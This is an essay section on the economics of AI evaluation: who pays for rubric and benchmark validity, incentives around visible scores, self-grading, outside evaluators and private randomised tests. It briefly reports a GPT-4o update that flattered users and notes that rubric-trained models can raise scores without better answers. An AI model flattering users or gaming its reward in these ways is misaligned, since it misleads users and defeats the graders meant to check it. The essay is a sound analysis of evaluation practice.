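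Evidence from pay is mixed on how much organisations value this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes the writing and annotation of test cases as often low-paid, unstable gig work. But Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, found that experts on one platform earned about 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% for the hardest tasks and scarcest qualifications, and close to zero for routine tasks. The data cover more than 1,000 professionals and come from micro1, which supplies such experts to AI developers and so benefits if buyers believe they are scarce.

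Both descriptions can be true because routine annotation and specialist judgement are different jobs. A high premium for expert judgement shows that buyers want more of it than is easily available, and it means that each extra dollar buys less, but it doesn't prove underinvestment.

Outside evaluators say they lack time and access as well as money. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and the connection's usage caps ruled out large or thorough tests.

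Some tests are also becoming very expensive to build. The company EquiStamp was asked to make a harder cybersecurity test that would require a model to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them could cost up to $1 million before anybody ran it. These accounts show that evaluators face limits, but they come from people who would benefit from more time and funding.

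### Shared benefits and private costs

Esposito and Zhang argue that the makers of public tests spend too little on validity because most of the benefit goes to others. A sound test helps rival developers, customers and regulators, while its maker pays the experts. In their model, the best level of spending for everyone is the point where the last dollar creates a dollar of benefit. The maker stops earlier, because it considers only its own share:

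$$\text{best for everyone: } v(I) = c(I) \qquad\qquad \text{best for the maker: } \alpha\,v(I) = c(I)$$

Here $I$ is the amount invested, $v$ is the total benefit from a little more investment and $c$ is its cost. The maker's share of the benefit is $\alpha$, which is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the benefit of checking a test grows with the square root of the amount spent, and the maker receives half of it:

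| Spent on checks | Total benefit | Net gain for everyone | Net gain for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The maker does best by spending $25,000, although $100,000 would be best overall. At $25,000, another dollar would create $2 of benefit, but the maker would receive only $1 of it.

The size of the shortfall depends on $\alpha$, which, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge, nobody has measured. Their argument also applies to other work, since a developer that improves its model or releases a product also captures only part of the benefit. To show that graders are underfunded relative to products, researchers would have to show that developers capture a smaller share of the benefit from graders.

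The argument is much weaker for private graders. If a company fixes the rubric it uses to train its own health assistant, it gets most of the benefit itself. The industry could therefore spend heavily on private graders while public tests deteriorate. Each company would also pay to solve problems that others had already solved, and Esposito and Zhang believe this duplication is happening.

### Visible scores and unwelcome corrections

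A developer can advertise a rise in score from 70 to 80 much more easily than it can advertise that a score of 70 has become more trustworthy. This is the multitask problem from the theory section, in which employers reward the part of the work they can see. One safety-test developer interviewed by Li and colleagues thought companies often published such tests as part of a public relations campaign.

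*The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 was new, describes a similar pressure on outside evaluators. A report that a model can do something alarming attracts attention whether the model does it in 1% of runs or 50%. Evaluators get little extra credit for carefully measuring how often it happens, even though buyers and regulators need to know.

Failures are also visible, which can prompt a company to spend more on grading. OpenAI, for example, added sycophancy tests to its release process only after it had released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Public failures may therefore correct underinvestment only after it has harmed users.

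Better grading can also make a company's results look worse. Splitting the combined criteria in HealthBench Professional, for example, lowered the scores of all six models that Dixit and Hosseini compared. If only one company adopted the stricter version, its model would seem to have fallen behind. The problem would largely disappear if every company regraded at once, since the models' order didn't change.

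Repairing a test that rejects correct answers raises scores, while other corrections can lower them, so a developer has a reason to look for such tests first. OpenAI audited only the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model often failed. It had a good reason to do this, but the choice made it more likely to find tests that reject correct answers.

Esposito and Zhang expect companies to try harder to influence tests as more money and regulation depend on the scores. A company could do this without falsifying anything, by favouring tests in areas where its AI is strong or by supporting the retirement of a test once its AI starts to lose. This prediction comes from their model, and they don't measure how often it happens. OpenAI's audits are evidence against it, because the company publicly criticised tests that it had created or recommended.

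### Work whose quality is hard to measure

Managers can't easily reward an improvement that nobody can measure. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 13 of whom had trouble deciding what to measure or what counted as good. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues built a mental health test and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He needed several training sessions and rounds of annotation to get acceptable agreement, which still didn't prove that the experts' shared standard was right.

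Organisations may spend too little on grading because it is hard to tell whether a new rubric is better than the old one. But a team that can't tell may be right to spend its money elsewhere.

Still, some useful checks are cheap. Editing a few hundred answers and regrading them, as the ProRubric team did, can expose a serious fault in a rubric before a developer pays for a training run, though it can't prove that the rubric is valid. A team unsure whether spending on grading will pay off can start with a test of this size.

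### Release dates and self-grading

Deadlines leave less time for checking and make it harder to act on the results. One person told van der Maden and colleagues that co-workers responded to problems found late in development by saying, "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The team was then stuck with faults that nobody would pay to fix. Another person recommended building the grading tools before the product's features, so that the team can use them throughout development.

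Delaying a release makes users wait longer for a better product, and some faults appear only when thousands of people use it. One interviewee said the effort should be proportional to what is at stake. A recipe assistant needs much less checking than one that advises the parents of sick babies. More time for testing doesn't always help, either, because a company can override its testers' doubts, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

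A developer that grades its own models chooses which tests to run, which judge to use and which results to publish. It can misuse that control without lying, for example by publishing only the test on which its model did best. But developers can also see training records, user complaints and unreleased models that outsiders can't, so a ban on self-grading would remove some of the best-informed graders. It makes more sense to let developers keep their own tests and have somebody else check the results that customers and regulators rely on.

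### The market for expert rubrics

AI developers already spend a great deal on human expertise. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers to create training data and evaluate models' answers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to a report by The Information described in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About $560 million (91%) came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

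Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. That would be roughly $410 million in six months, enough for about four million hours of work at the $100 an hour that PaperBench assumed for an expert. Other suppliers include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI.

Investors expect the market to grow. In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value in October 2025. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) describes the funding as a way to bring the evaluation of AI agents to other businesses. Mercor expects to earn more from start-ups and large companies outside AI than from foundation model developers by 2028, though it was seeking investment when it made this forecast.

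These figures show that AI companies do pay for expert judgement. They have a commercial reason to do so, because a rubric can now supply the reward in training, and a bad reward can waste the whole training run.

The figures don't show how much of the money improves validity. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company's work for AI developers and for other businesses draws on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure. Mercor's revenue therefore includes payment for producing material that trains a model as well as for checking whether the model has improved. An order for 10,000 new rubrics would add to that revenue even if nobody tested whether the rubrics rewarded good answers.

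More rubrics can raise scores without improving the answers. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, more criteria of the same kind might have made the trained model's replies even worse. An outsider would need to know how much a developer spends on held-out criteria, rubric-free comparisons and expert checks of the trained model's answers to judge whether its spending makes the grading more valid.

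Customers outside the AI industry may have a stronger reason to pay for valid grading. A bank that buys an agent to process documents loses money if the agent makes mistakes, whatever its score. But the bank will only push for better grading if it notices the mistakes. Users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so customer demand won't correct a fault that customers enjoy.

The repair of SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding test, gives a rough idea of what spending on checks can achieve. Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing faults that earlier audits had flagged, which would cost about $40,000 at $100 an hour. That is one ten-thousandth of Mercor's estimated payments to contractors in half a year. The wider project repaired or removed about two thirds of the tasks. Its full cost was higher because the earlier audits and the repairs also took time. This case probably overstates the usual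 return, since researchers are less likely to publish an audit that finds nothing.

Even so, a developer that relied on the faulty test could have paid for that review many times over for the price of a few of Mercor's projects. Underinvestment is therefore most plausible in maintaining public tests, where checks can be cheap and many companies benefit, and less plausible in buying training rubrics, where money is plentiful but it is unclear what it buys.

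### Outside evaluators and shared funding

Outside evaluators can reduce the conflict of interest in self-grading, but only if they don't depend on the company they evaluate. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with AI companies because the companies give them access voluntarily. An evaluator might fear losing access to the next model if it publishes an embarrassing result. Rules that guaranteed access and a minimum testing period would help more than hiring more evaluators.

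Testing earlier would also help. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could cause harm during training or internal tests, before its public release. Early testing would help with ordinary quality too. In the ProRubric team's medical experiments, most of the harm came early in training, so an evaluator who started just before release would have found the fault too late to correct it easily.

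A test's maker pays for it while others benefit, a problem that shared funding addresses. Esposito and Zhang propose public institutes, independent of AI companies, that would build and maintain tests and pay experts to help. They compare these institutes to the bodies that maintain measurement standards. If four companies each received a quarter of a test's benefit and paid a quarter of its cost, each would want the level of checking that is best for all four. But any of them could refuse to pay and still use the public test, so voluntary funding may fall short.

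Public money has risks as well. A public institute might neglect old tests and fund new ones because they attract attention. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) notes that HELM, a large collection of tests run by researchers at Stanford, added only about 20 in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds every year. The bottleneck was often the work of adding tests to the collection. A funder could set aside a fixed budget for maintenance, to review tasks and retire those that no longer work.

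### Private and randomised tests

Truong and colleagues study how a test-maker with limited knowledge can encourage a developer to improve skills that the test doesn't cover. Suppose the makers of a health test have tasks on urgent care and home care but none on drug safety. If they publish the list of tasks, a developer that cares only about the score has no reason to work on drug safety. If they keep the list secret and choose tasks at random, the developer may work on drug safety in case it comes up.

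How well the method works depends on what the developer believes about the test. Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the developer's choice can fall short of the best one for society, and this limit shrinks as those beliefs get closer to the real importance of each task. A well-informed developer that assumes the test-maker is equally well informed would prepare for everything that matters, but one that guessed the test covered only urgent care would still neglect the rest.

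Repeated tests give the secret away. Each round shows the developer which tasks the maker uses, so it gradually learns that drug safety never appears. Using fewer tasks per round slows this down but makes scores noisier. In the example below, a model's scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the developer starts out as confident in its beliefs as if it had already seen 1,000 tasks:

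| Tasks in each round | Standard error of the score | Rounds until past tests count as much as the developer's first beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 points | 250 |
| 25 | 4 points | 40 |
| 100 | 2 points | 10 |

If there are only four tasks, the pattern stays secret for a long time, but a ten-point gap between two models could easily be chance. Using 100 tasks makes the score much more precise but lets the developer learn the pattern quickly.

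The test-maker can escape this trade-off only by adding the missing skills over time, which it could find through incident reports, user complaints and reviews of coverage. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and gave the test-maker access to tasks on only four of eight skills. When the test-maker never corrected its coverage, the developer's choices kept drifting further from what was best. With corrections, the gap grew at first and then shrank. The worst results came from publishing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many tests.

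The simulation used real answers to estimate the skills, but it modelled the developer with a mathematical formula. It is therefore evidence about incentives, not about how much companies spend. Keeping tests secret would also make outside audits harder, because a private test can have faults that outsiders can't see. Aggarwal and Hu could estimate how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified have overly strict tests because they could read the tasks and their tests.

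Esposito and Zhang suggest keeping current tasks private while publishing how experts wrote them, who governs the test, how its makers check for leaks and when they retire old tasks. A trusted outsider could inspect the private tasks, and the makers could publish them after retiring them. Users would still need some trust, but they would have more information than a score alone.

### Credit for audits and maintenance

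Researchers usually gain more recognition for a new test than for repairing an old one. One safety-test developer said he abandoned his plans because he couldn't see any use of his work, a problem that credit for audits would address. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as the standards agency NIST could track which tests people use and report this to the tests' developers. They also want shared rules for updating and retiring tests, like the version numbers and withdrawal notices used in software.

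Conferences and funders could treat a confirmed correction as a research result, and companies could count it in promotions. They would do better to credit repairs only after an independent reviewer has confirmed them, because some reports of faults are wrong, as the engineers who checked SWE-bench Pro found. Careful audits that find little wrong would also need credit, since otherwise auditors would have a reason to produce dramatic results.

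Recognising people for audits costs little, but it probably isn't enough on its own. Recognition doesn't fund months of expert work, and an employee who gets credit for an audit may still lack permission to publish it.

### Doubts about more evaluation

Some critics doubt that more evaluation helps at all. *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that when companies release models despite alarming results, people get used to ignoring such results. It says evaluators should oppose a release if their results show danger, and that dramatic reports about merely possible future problems make later warnings easier to dismiss. More tests of the same kind would then make later tests less useful.

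The essay's claim that results had no effect on releases was about the time of o1 and may no longer be true. After the GPT-4o failure, for example, OpenAI promised to block releases over certain behaviour problems. But the argument still applies wherever a team collects scores and doesn't act on them, as with the product teams that had no plan for a low score.

A more radical criticism is that outside evaluation shifts the burden of proof from the company, which would otherwise have to show that its model is safe, to the public, which has to find somebody who can show that it is dangerous. Supporters of outside evaluation reply that a law requiring safety tests will be easier to pass and enforce if competent testers already exist. This dispute is mostly about dangerous models and regulation. A company that wants its health assistant to give better advice still needs a way to tell good replies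 from bad ones, whoever has to prove that the product is safe.

For ordinary products, the criticism supports having teams decide how they will act on a grading result before they pay for it. *The AI Eval Political Economy* recommends that evaluations end in a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release. A team training a health assistant could agree in advance to stop training if the assistant's score on held-out criteria fell by five points, and to have a doctor read a sample of its replies before resuming.
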